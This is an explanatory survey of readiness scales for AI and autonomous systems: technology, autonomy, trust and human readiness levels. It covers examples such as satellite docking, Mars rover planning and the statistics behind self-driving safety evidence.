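The assessor first looks for the most realistic setting in which the system has demonstrably worked. Level 1 is only theory, and level 2 involves experiments on sample or synthetic data. Level 3 requires results in a testbed, such as a public benchmark. At level 4 the parts work together in a controlled setting, and at level 5 the system has handled real data from its intended use. At level 6 the model works within a larger process, and its developers have demonstrated it to people outside the research team. At level 7 a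 prototype runs in the real setting, possibly in shadow mode. At level 8 the complete system has passed tests against all its requirements and, in a regulated field, the authority has certified it.

Level 9 requires sustained operation, monitoring for shift and declining performance, and a process for retraining or feedback. A system that works every day without monitoring therefore stays at level 8. This improves on TRL 9, which a space technology can reach with one successful mission, and on ARL 9, which requires repeated use but no monitoring.

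Vasquez and colleagues then apply caps in six dimensions. These are the definition of the task and its success criteria, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, the capture of expert knowledge, and the choice and testing of the learning method. If a description reveals a gap in one of them, the system can score no higher than 6 or, for a more serious gap, 4. A system in a regulated field with no stated certificate can score no higher than 7. The final level is the lowest of all these numbers:

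level = min(evidence, six caps, certification limit)

Suppose a company has run a fire detector on a satellite in shadow mode for a whole season. This evidence supports level 7. But the company trained the detector partly on pictures licensed for research, and it admits in its report that nobody knows whether the licence covers a commercial service. Unclear legality caps the score at 4. If the other dimensions have no gaps and the service needs no certificate, the calculation is min(7, 9, 9, 9, 4, 9, 9, 9) = 4.

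If the owner of the pictures then grants a commercial licence, the score returns to 7 without any change to the detector. If the owner refuses, the company may have to retrain the model without those pictures, and the new version would need its own assessment. The cap is therefore a reasonable warning to an investor, but it is less informative about danger because a licence dispute does not make fires harder to detect. The dispute would become a safety problem if a fire service came to depend on the alerts and the company had to withdraw them.

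The company would have scored 7 from the start if it had left the licence out of its report. Vasquez and colleagues don't lower a score when a description omits a dimension. They cap it only when the description contains evidence of a gap, because, they argue, the assessor sees only a written description. But this rule favours developers who disclose less, and a safety assessor would want the opposite. NASA's assessors need a satisfactory answer to every question on their list. Vasquez and colleagues follow a similar principle for certification, where a missing statement does lower the score.

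Their other rules are stricter. Plans do not count toward a level, and an assessor who is unsure between two levels has to choose the lower one. A project does not get credit for the maturity of a pretrained model it uses, so a team that builds a fire-alert service on a mature commercial model still has to test the service. The level also depends on where the system is meant to be used. If a company offers a detector for use worldwide but has tested it only in Oregon, the assessor has to decide what level those tests support for worldwide use. The company could get a higher level by limiting its claim to Oregon, which is fair as long as it also sells the detector only there.

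### Scales for particular uses

Other developers have built their scales around the intended use. Müller, Roth and Kreimeyer's Use Case-Centered AI Readiness Level of 2026 has eleven levels. According to Vasquez and colleagues, it requires a team to define the problem in its field, audit the data and address legal compliance before starting the technical work. MLTRL makes legal compliance mandatory only at the level 6 review, when a team may already have spent years on a model it cannot lawfully use.

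Medicine has several versions of the TRL, which agree fairly well on the early stages but differ near the top. The table compares the scale that an engineering journal recommends to its authors in *The Need for Demonstrated Clinical Translational Evidence* with those in three reviews, *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* and *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*.

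| Scale | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Real-time testing | Integration into the workflow | Clinical testing | Integration into practice |
| Deep brain stimulation | Evaluation on newly collected patient data | Pilot deployment | Routine use in an institution | Use at several centres or regulatory clearance |
| Deaths of newborns | Pilot with new patients | Prototype connected to health records | Clinical trial | Proven system in service |
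| Engineering journal | Early studies with patients | Full clinical trials | Full clinical trials and regulatory submissions | Widespread use with long-term outcome data |

A "clinical TRL 8" can therefore mean that doctors are still testing a system or that they already use it routinely. The difference matters for software that adjusts an electrical brain implant. On that review's scale, routine use comes one level before regulatory clearance. On the intensive-care scale, clinical testing comes before routine use, which is the safer order.

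Few systems have advanced far enough for these differences to matter. All 46 models in the review of newborn deaths were at levels 3 to 5, and none had reached a pilot with new patients. *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems* reports a similar pattern for software that takes medical histories and decides how urgently patients need care, with 76 of 86 studies at level 5 or below on a clinical scale.

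### Order of development and safety

Developing a system in a good order helps with safety because developers find problems while they are still easy to fix. If the ACTIONS team had followed MLTRL, it would have had to test its detector on data from different sources by level 6 and would probably have discovered the trouble with cities before independent testers did. But the reviewers could still have let the detector graduate with the weakness recorded on its card. MLTRL sets no maximum error rate, and neither do the AI Watch ratings or the Unified AI Readiness Level. Lavin and colleagues name random seeds as a source of failures but do not say how many times developers should repeat the training with different seeds.

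Facial recognition can receive a high TRL despite a known harm. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated recognition in crowded public places at TRL 5 to 9, with the police among its main users. They treated recognition that is equally accurate across age, sex and ethnicity as a broader version of the technology, and rated it at TRL 3 to 5. They also noted criticism of Microsoft, IBM and other companies for software that identified fair-skinned men far more reliably than darker-skinned women. A police force could therefore buy a system at TRL 9 that was much more likely to misidentify some people than others. This is possible because, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues state, their TRL estimates "do not explicitly depend on risks".

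MLTRL includes a risk calculation. For each requirement, developers multiply the probability of failure by the value of the component, rated from 1 to 10. A 1 per cent chance that the most valuable component fails scores 0.1 (0.01 × 10), while a 20 per cent chance that the least valuable one fails scores 0.2, so the trivial problem is ranked as the larger risk. The US military's matrix does the opposite, ranking a remote chance of catastrophe above a frequent nuisance. Because MLTRL's scale ends at 10, a failure that kills someone can be weighted at most ten times as heavily as one that hardly matters. The formula may help a team decide which part of an app to test first, but it is unsuitable for deciding whether a safety-critical system is safe enough.

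Monitoring has a similar gap. At MLTRL level 9, engineers log the incoming data and the model's predictions, look for shifts in them and send warnings to the developers. This can reveal a problem before the true outcomes are known, which is often much later. A fire service might learn of a missed fire only days afterwards, but its engineers could see at once that the satellite's pictures had become darker. Neither Lavin and colleagues nor Vasquez and colleagues specify how large a shift must be before the system is taken out of service, or who has the authority to withdraw it.

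That authority lies with the organisation using the system, but these scales mostly rate the system. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) similarly criticises ordinary TRLs for leaving out conditions such as data-sharing agreements and human oversight. Some military and space scales go further. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) lists human readiness among five criteria for military AI, and the STAR Levels rate trust separately from autonomy.

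## What do scales for autonomy add about trust and human operators?

When an autonomous system takes over decisions from people, those responsible for it have to decide how much authority to hand over. The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness (STAR) Levels rate that handover separately from the technology. The scale came from a working group that the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office set up in 2019, and Hobbs and colleagues published it in 2022 as a supplement to the TRL.

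They give three reasons why TRLs fit autonomy badly. First, engineers can weigh a camera and measure its power use, but in an autonomous system they have to assess the quality of decisions. Those decisions depend on the data and commands the system receives, and the system has to decide well in a wide range of situations that nobody can fully list in advance. Second, autonomy moves authority from people to a machine, so the operators need grounds for trusting something that lacks a human controller's values and sense of context. Third, testing is difficult because engineers can't completely reproduce the radiation, gravity and dust of space on the ground, and a mistake during a test in orbit could cause a collision whose debris causes more collisions.

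The transfer of authority justifies a new scale because no TRL measures how much of that transfer the operators have accepted. The difficulty of testing is hardly enough reason by itself, since a new engine is also hard to test on the ground.

### Four aspects of autonomy and nine levels of trust

The autonomy scale runs from 1 to 9, and each level has requirements for four aspects of the system. Assurance is how far engineers have shown that the system behaves correctly. Context is how far they have defined its role and adapted it to the setting where it will operate. Implementation is the state of the software, and operations is how well the system and its operators work together.

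At level 5, for example, engineers test the algorithms in real time on highly realistic inputs, such as recordings from earlier missions. They determine how much computing power, memory and data the system needs, and complete prototypes of all the algorithms. They also build an interface that shows operators what the system perceives and how it reaches its decisions. Apart from the interface, most of this is similar to NASA's TRL 5. By level 8, tests must confirm that the operations team understands the system well enough to direct it.

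Hobbs and colleagues do not explain how to score a system whose four aspects have reached different levels. Using the lowest level would be the cautious choice, since excellent software doesn't help an operator who cannot tell what it is about to do.

Trust has its own scale of nine levels. Hobbs and colleagues treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable and distinguish it from trustworthiness, which is how competent the system really is, given its authority and the possible consequences of its actions. The trust level depends on who has judged the system and under what conditions.

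| Trust level | Who must be satisfied | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designer | Whether the concept should perform acceptably |
| 2 | Designer | Whether the system's performance is understandable |
| 3 | Tester | Performance of the task |
| 4 | Tester | Performance in several conditions, including some that could cause errors |
| 5 | Operator | Performance in a simulation |
| 6 | Operator | Performance in a relevant environment |
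| 7 | Operator | Performance in the operational environment |
| 8 | Operator | Performance in several conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators | Performance in several conditions |

From level 3 upward, whoever judges the system must find its performance acceptable and understandable. Hobbs and colleagues explain "understandable" as "traceable and logical". The scale's best feature is that testers and operators have to see the system in conditions that cause errors, because an operator who has only watched it succeed doesn't know what its failures look like.

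The scale leaves out most of the people who could be harmed. Hobbs and colleagues cite a study by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, that lists who has a stake in an autonomous system. The list includes regulators, insurers and the wider community, whose safety and property are at risk. If two satellites collide, the debris threatens other people's spacecraft, but the owners of those spacecraft have no say in the trust level, just as the people below a dam have no say in the ARL of its snow maps.

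### A satellite that learns to dock

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate both scales with a hypothetical company that wants to service satellites in orbit. Its spacecraft, the chaser, has to approach and dock with another satellite. Spacecraft have docked since 1966, when Neil Armstrong did it by hand, and the Soviet Union did it automatically a year later. The company's innovation is to control the chaser with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

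At level 1, the company chooses this approach and considers the risks. At level 2, researchers train the network in a very simple simulation that treats the chaser as a point mass, and decide to judge the network by the fuel and time it uses. At level 3, the simulated chaser can also rotate. Because the engineers can see little or nothing of how the network reaches its decisions, they compare designs for run-time assurance. Operators tell them which settings they want to be able to adjust.

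The level 4 simulation is more detailed and includes the moment when the two spacecraft touch. Operators watch demonstrations and say what information they would need from the chaser to be sure it was safe. At level 5, the engineers run the full mission on a processor like the one that will fly, using a ground-based stand-in for the spacecraft. At level 6, they install the system on the actual hardware and give it normal and abnormal inputs.

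At level 7, the chaser goes into orbit but its partner is simulated by a computer on the ground, so the two cannot collide. Hobbs and colleagues also suggest a useful intermediate test, in which two real spacecraft stay 50 kilometres apart while their software works as if they were 1 kilometre apart.

At level 8, two real spacecraft approach each other in stages. At each stage, the chaser plans its next move and requests the operators' permission before making it. After a successful docking, the operators back the chaser away and repeat the exercise from other angles and in different light. At level 9, the system has succeeded in several programmes, and engineers continue to monitor it for odd behaviour.

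Meanwhile, the system moves up the trust levels. The designer considers the approach reasonable, and testers accept the network's performance in simulation. Operators then accept its performance on the ground stand-in, on the flight hardware and in a set of planned tasks in orbit. For trust level 8, they must also accept its performance from many starting positions and in other jobs, such as inspecting a satellite or flying in formation.

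The autonomy definition for level 8 requires a finished system that has passed all its formal tests, but in the example the engineers are still adjusting the interface and adding scenarios. A customer told only "STAR Level 8" could not tell whether testing was over.

More seriously, the trust levels for the docking example drop the requirement that people understand the system, and say only that they find the network's performance "acceptable" or "as expected". Understanding is the hardest problem with using a neural network. The level 5 interface is supposed to show the network's reasons for its decisions, but Hobbs and colleagues do not explain how engineers would obtain them. If assessors enforced the requirement strictly, the network might never get past trust level 1, but if they accepted good behaviour instead, the trust levels would show little more than that people had watched the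 tests and been satisfied.

### Too much trust and too little

The two scales are meant to show when operators' trust in a system does not match its readiness. Suppose the operators let the network approach a crewed space station when it has only ever docked in simulation. Their trust is high but its readiness is low, which Hobbs and colleagues call over-confidence. This leads to misuse, in which people rely on automation in situations it does not suit. If the network has docked safely in several programmes but the operators still insist on steering by hand, they are under-confident. This leads to disuse, which wastes time and money and could be dangerous if the operators steer worse than the network.

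Hobbs and colleagues review research which found that people's trust in automation often doesn't match its performance. People tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes an error. They are less forgiving of a machine than of a person. One military pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn a system off and lose its benefits. Other research found that pilots disable even critical alarms that go off falsely too often. The ACTIONS team also worried about operators receiving too many false fire alerts.

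People with a very high workload are also likely to rely on an automated assistant they don't trust. A survey of trust would therefore miss some of the most worrying cases, such as a targeting officer who doubts the software but has little time to review each target.

The trust scale would also miss many cases of over-trust, because it records who has examined and approved a system, not how far people rely on it. An operator who has never seen the docking network might be happy to hand it the controls. That is over-trust in the ordinary sense, but the network could still be at trust level 1 because only its designer has examined it. A system reaches trust level 7 only after an operator approves it in its operational environment, and few systems at a low autonomy level will get that far.

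A better test would compare operators' decisions with the correct ones. In an invented example, the network proposes 100 approach plans in a simulator, 90 of them safe and 10 that would end in a collision. The operators approve 88 of the safe plans and 8 of the dangerous ones. Having approved 96 of the 100 plans, they would probably describe the system as acceptable, which is enough for trust level 5. But they caught only 2 of the 10 dangerous plans, so their supervision adds little protection.

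Equal scores on the autonomy and trust scales do not prove that trust is well matched to the system. Both scales are ordinal, and nobody has shown that trust level 6 is the right amount of trust for a system at autonomy level 6.

### Acceptance is not correctness

The top trust level requires that the system's performance be "universally accepted and understood by the community of operators". But every operator could accept a system with a rare fault that none of them has encountered. In the docking example, operators also request the system for their missions, which shows that it is popular. A safety reviewer would learn more from one operator who objected and could explain why. But that objection would keep the system from the top level, so a manager who wanted the top score would have a reason to press the operator to agree.

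The autonomy levels seem to contain a copying mistake. Levels 3 and 7 have the same implementation requirement, word for word, which says that the algorithms "are maturing" and developers have coded early prototypes. Yet by level 6 the code must already comply with all the standards for flight software. If the levels are read literally, the software requirement becomes much easier at level 7, just as the system goes into its real environment. An assessor could sensibly carry over the requirement from level 6, but another assessor might correct the mistake differently.

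Level 9 is stricter than its TRL counterpart because it requires success in "multiple programs". Terrain relative navigation's single landing would not have been enough for level 9. The stricter rule suits autonomy, since different missions put a system in different situations. But Hobbs and colleagues do not specify how many programmes or successes they require, and a system built for a single mission could never reach level 9, however long it worked.

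Under the definitions of levels 7 and 9, a system "may" have run-time assurance but does not have to. In the docking example, the engineers recognise by level 3 that they need a monitor to restrain the network, so it seems odd that a similar network could reach the top of the scale without one.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the levels as a starting point for discussion and ask readers to report how well they work in practice. They demonstrate the scale on the imaginary docking mission, which can show how assessors would use it but not whether it would help them avoid an accident.

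### Five requirements for military AI

The defence AI Readiness Level, a scale for military AI, covers some of the gaps in the STAR Levels. Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024) introduced it in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*. It adds five minimum requirements to the TRL. A year later, Browne, who is an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey explained the requirements in more detail in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*. The table condenses their definitions.

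| Requirement | Meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The system acts within its commanders' intentions, ethical limits and the rules of engagement | Testers who try to provoke forbidden actions, such as an attack in a no-strike zone, do not succeed |
| Justified confidence | Tests show that the system does its job at an acceptable risk | Error rates in many scenarios, including stress tests |
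| Governance | An organisation can oversee the system throughout its life | Independent audits, records of each version, people responsible for monitoring, and a way to shut the system down |
| Data readiness | The data represent the conditions of use | Winter pictures in the training data of a drone that will fly in winter |
| Human readiness | The people involved are prepared to work with the system | Trained operators, written procedures and results from exercises |

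A high score on one requirement is not supposed to make up for failure on another. A target-recognition program with excellent test results would still be unready if its operators didn't know when to doubt it. Browne and Bailey also want an independent team to make the assessment, to counter developers' optimism, whereas a company can assess its own product under MLTRL.

Their account of justified confidence is more useful for safety than anything in the TRL definitions, because it ties the acceptable error rate to what the system does. A 5 per cent error rate might be tolerable in a program that makes recommendations but not in one that controls a lethal weapon. For safety-critical functions, they expect that testers may need thousands of simulated missions, but they do not work out how many. They say a language model that makes up information in 10 per cent of trials would not be ready,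 but they leave assessors to decide what rate would be acceptable for any particular use.

Governance includes practical matters that engineers could easily overlook. For example, the purchase contract should give the military the right to inspect and update the model. Browne and Bailey admit that governance can turn into box-ticking and that complete assurance of alignment is probably impossible. A system passes if extensive tests reveal no violation, so the result depends on how inventive the testers were.

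Commanders may still field a system that falls short on one requirement if the need is urgent. Browne and Bailey write that in other cases, a low score on a requirement such as alignment or justified confidence should stop deployment until the developers correct the problem. When commanders go ahead despite a shortfall, the framework's main benefit may be that somebody has to record it, so the commanders accept it knowingly.

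The strike on the school in Minab, which press reports blamed largely on an outdated record, is a hard test for these requirements. Data readiness mostly concerns the data used to train and test a model, so an assessor might not have checked the age of the target files. The governance requirements would have been more likely to help, because they include human review of AI-generated targets and continue after deployment. An assessor could also have treated the reported staff cuts as a new failure.

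The evidence for the framework comes from interviews and worked cases. According to Vasquez and colleagues, Browne and colleagues interviewed defence experts, who considered the TRL an ineffective measure for AI, and then applied the new scale to several systems. Commercially mature systems, at TRL 9, could score as low as 1 on the new scale. This is possible because a system must meet minimum thresholds in all five areas before it can advance, so a product that fails one of the first thresholds stays at the bottom even if it has sold successfully for years.

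Browne and colleagues describe the systems they rated as "hypothetical", so the scores are not evidence about how many products on the market would fail. They do show how the rules work, and they support the point that a TRL of 9 leaves these five questions open. The interviews are evidence of dissatisfaction with the TRL among people who know the field. That is a good reason to look for an alternative, but it does not establish that this one leads to safer decisions.

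### Is the system ready for its users?

"Human readiness" has two meanings. Browne and Bailey use it mainly to mean how well prepared the people are. The American standard ANSI/HFES 400, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), defines it as the readiness of a technology for its intended human users. Both call the score a Human Readiness Level (HRL), so readers have to check which meaning a report uses.

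When operators keep making the same mistake, an assessor who is rating the people may recommend more training, while one who is rating the technology may ask for a new control panel. Browne and Bailey include interface design, but most of their suggested measures concern training and exercises. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*, Judi See, the engineer who led work on the standard, explains the danger of considering users only late in the process. Once the design is fixed, See says, "what you're left to do is train the user".

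See formed a working group in 2019 to develop an idea that others had proposed in 2010. More than 30 specialists defined nine levels, wrote criteria for entering and leaving each one, and tried the scale on historical cases in tabletop exercises. They matched the levels to the TRL so that a project could advance on both together. At level 4, for example, engineers check components on a laboratory bench while human-factors specialists compare possible designs using models and trials of parts of the task.

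In Hobbs and colleagues' summary of the higher levels, representative users at level 7 test the system across a range of tasks in the operational environment. At level 8, the users and the finished system together have passed their tests and gained approval in mission operations. At level 9, the intended users succeed across the full range of operating conditions while somebody systematically monitors errors and accidents. Neither TRL 9 nor ARL 9 includes this monitoring.

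The standard could also correct the main weakness of the STAR trust levels, which is that operators can approve a docking system they supervise badly. In a test of human readiness, testers can count the operators' mistakes. If the operators in the simulator approved eight dangerous plans out of ten, the designers would have to find out whether the display hid the danger, the operators had too little time, or they had stopped checking the plans.

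Johns Hopkins APL (2022), a research laboratory that helped develop the scale, gives an example of what happens without such testing. The developers of an Army system had not fully analysed users' tasks, had not required that soldiers be able to carry the system, and had neglected users' physical and mental abilities. These omissions would not necessarily have lowered the system's TRL.

According to *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, human error plays a part in 60 to 90 per cent of accidents and incidents across a range of fields. Better design would not necessarily prevent all of these, because people also make mistakes with well-designed equipment. However, investigators may blame an operator for an error that a confusing display made likely. Even if design contributed to only a fraction of these errors, the design would be worth testing before the equipment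 went into service.

The US Defense Department has adopted the standard (USD(R&E), *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025). Sandia National Laboratories report that the Federal Aviation Administration is working out how to use it too. An engineer at the defence contractor CACI has applied it to four software programs that help the Army command its artillery, and says it helps check human performance before a system reaches the battlefield. These are signs that people find the scale practical, but its developers have not published a comparison of accident rates with and without it. Such a comparison would take years.

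### Earning authority on Mars

Operators of NASA's Mars rovers have given software more authority as they gained experience with it. One program, AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), looks through a rover's pictures and chooses targets that match criteria set by scientists. Engineers sent it to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, when the rover had been on Mars for almost six years. The rover had completed its main mission, so the team was more willing to risk trying something new.

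At first, AEGIS planned observations without carrying them out. The team gradually let it perform more of the planning steps, and allowed it to take the pictures only after they had gained confidence in its choices. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even software whose plans are not carried out could corrupt important data or interfere with other programs. They consider good software engineering a sufficient defence in most cases.

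Curiosity has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016 to choose targets for an instrument that analyses rocks from a distance. After these successes, NASA included it in Perseverance's main mission from the start. Its use on three rovers seems to satisfy the STAR requirement for success in multiple programmes. But a bad choice of rock usually wastes one observation, so operators can learn little from this record about whether to trust software with a task that could destroy the rover.

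Driving is such a task. In 2009, the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out. Curiosity protects itself with software that checks its condition eight times a second during a drive and stops the rover if, for example, it tilts beyond a set limit. This is a simple form of run-time assurance. It suits a rover because stopping is usually safe and gives the team on Earth time to decide what to do. A spacecraft in the last seconds of a landing cannot stop and wait for instructions. The check also works only if the rover's measurements reveal the danger, preferably before the wheels sink.

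The European Space Agency saw trust grow much faster when it tested a rover in Chile's Atacama Desert. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the autonomous functions worked as expected for several days, and the operators began giving the rover more complex tasks with less detailed instructions. Gradually increasing the difficulty is sensible in a desert where people can rescue the rover. But over-trust can begin the same way, since the rover may have worked well for several days only because nothing difficult happened.

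The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, to help plan the Perseverance rover's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. People on Earth normally plan a route by setting waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. For these drives, engineers gave that job to Claude. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the model identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital images and slope data, then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

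The model worked on Earth and had no direct control of the rover. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving. The model then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own plan, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They wanted to confirm that the commands would work with the rover's software, to predict its position along the route and to look for hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. An older onboard system, AutoNav, can steer around obstacles between waypoints, so the rover had some protection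 if the planned path was slightly wrong.

JPL and Anthropic describe the human contribution differently. JPL introduces the drives as following a route created "without the input of human route planners", and reports that the model used the same images and data as those planners. Anthropic reports that the planners also had ground-level pictures that the model had not seen. These showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover drivers adjusted the route there. The correction was small, but sand can immobilise a rover, as it did Spirit.

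The drives are therefore good evidence that a model can draft a usable route for people to check, but much weaker evidence that the rover could safely follow an unchecked one. Simulating a route does not prove it safe, however many variables are included, because a simulation can only predict hazards that are in its terrain model. On the STAR trust scale, the published accounts might support level 7 for planning with human review, since operators accepted the plans in real operations. Two drives are too few for level 8, which requires experience in conditions known to cause errors.

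The engineers estimate that the model will cut route-planning time in half. Anthropic expects the time saved to allow more drives and more science, which would give the reviewers more routes to check. After a few hundred good plans, the reviewers might start to look less carefully. JPL could test for this by occasionally slipping a route with a known hazard into the review, well before any commands go to Mars, and counting how often the engineers find it.

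## What does a successful demonstration show about the risk of failure?

Terrain relative navigation reached TRL 9 with one landing on Mars, but a single success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

Suppose a system has the same unknown chance of failing, *p*, each time someone uses it, and that the result of one use has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long run of successes would be very surprising. Statisticians often draw the line at 5 per cent, and ask how large *p* could be before the chance of such a run fell below that. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the limit:

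upper limit on *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Successes in a row, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

A system that fails 95% of the time still has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding on its only try. No engineer thinks the Mars lander was that unreliable, but the grounds for confidence are the years of tests and analysis before the landing, and the landing added little statistical evidence.

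The "95%" describes the test, not the probability that the system is good enough. It means that if the system were worse than the limit, at least 95 out of 100 such series of trials would include a failure. If one trial fails, the team needs 473 trials in total, instead of 299, to get the limit below 1 per cent. The team may instead fix the fault and start counting again from zero, which is legitimate, but the earlier successes then belong to a different version of the system.

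### Failure rates too low to measure

Some safety-critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of failure-free operation to support that figure, or some 340,000 years with a single unit. Requirements of this kind prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). In the 1993 paper, they argued that society was asking for dependability near or beyond what anyone could demonstrate, and that developers of the most critical software usually did not demonstrate it.

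That year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the same case with numbers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

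Even if developers track how fast a program improves as they remove its bugs, and extrapolate from that, the wait can still be impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this way from data on six programs in an earlier experiment. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. At that rate, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

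Redundancy does not solve the problem either. Engineers can combine several unreliable components into a very reliable system if the components fail independently, and this works well for hardware that wears out. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can show by experiment that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates, because the experiment would take as long as testing the whole system.

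Their argument has an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly. A flight computer may process ten inputs a second in service. If a system instead receives one input a month, and testers can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the same reliability target takes about 16 days. An emergency shutdown system is closer to this case than a self-driving car is.

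### Counting what engineers already know

Engineers can fairly object that they judge a rocket or a bridge on more than its count of successes. They also calculate the loads, build in margins, simulate conditions they cannot reproduce, and know how similar designs have performed. A parachute that has opened ten times in tests at well above the expected load deserves more trust than the 26 per cent in the table suggests.

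This reply is weaker for machine learning. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026), engineers can prove some restricted properties of a neural network, such as that small changes to an input won't change its output. They cannot yet prove that the system containing it is safe. So they depend more on testing for these systems, where tests are least able to show whether the system is safe.

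The other difficulty is deciding how much the earlier evidence should count. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor states how probable each possible failure rate is before the test, then updates those probabilities with the results. But few assessors could justify a complete set of probabilities, and when failures are rare, an arbitrary choice of probabilities can determine the conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) recommends conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below this target", then calculates and uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with that statement.

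In their worked example, a company wants 95 per cent confidence that its self-driving cars kill no more often than human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Before road testing, it is 90 per cent confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. If no deaths occur during testing, the least favourable prior assumption is a 0.9 probability that the cars are exactly 100 times safer and a 0.1 probability that they are only just worse than humans.

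The odds in favour of the safer possibility start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. The fatality-free miles therefore have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each mile without a death favours the safer possibility very slightly, by an amount that depends on the difference between the two death rates:

miles needed = ln(19/9) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million

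| Confidence before testing that the cars are 100 times safer | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| Not used (the 3/*n* rule) | 275 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

Earlier evidence can therefore greatly reduce the amount of test driving needed, but it must justify the initial confidence, and a company's general optimism is not enough. With the 90 per cent starting point, the road test raises confidence only to 95 per cent, so a regulator should put most of its effort into checking the basis for the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on run-time assurance, if the safety monitor is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.

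The method also requires a great deal of driving after a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one death, the company with 90 per cent confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. An assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion. The company needs more because, under the least favourable assumption, a car that met its target would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

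### Driverless miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made the figure of 275 million miles well known. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. That was the best case, with no deaths. If the cars' death rate was about the same as that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Google's self-driving fleet then had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

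Ten years later, Waymo, formerly Google's project, has driven nearly that distance, though after its release and with paying passengers. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences it published.

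| Type of crash | Waymo, approximate | Average human drivers, approximate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on these streets. The difference between 3 and 58 is much too large to be luck. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file, publishes the data for others to check, and follows peer-reviewed methods. The reduction was 96 per cent for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent for rear-end injury crashes.

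TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found fewer crashes. Over roughly 50 million miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin is an exception. But on Waymo's own measure, injury crashes there were 84 per cent below the human rate, so a city's record may depend on which crashes one counts.

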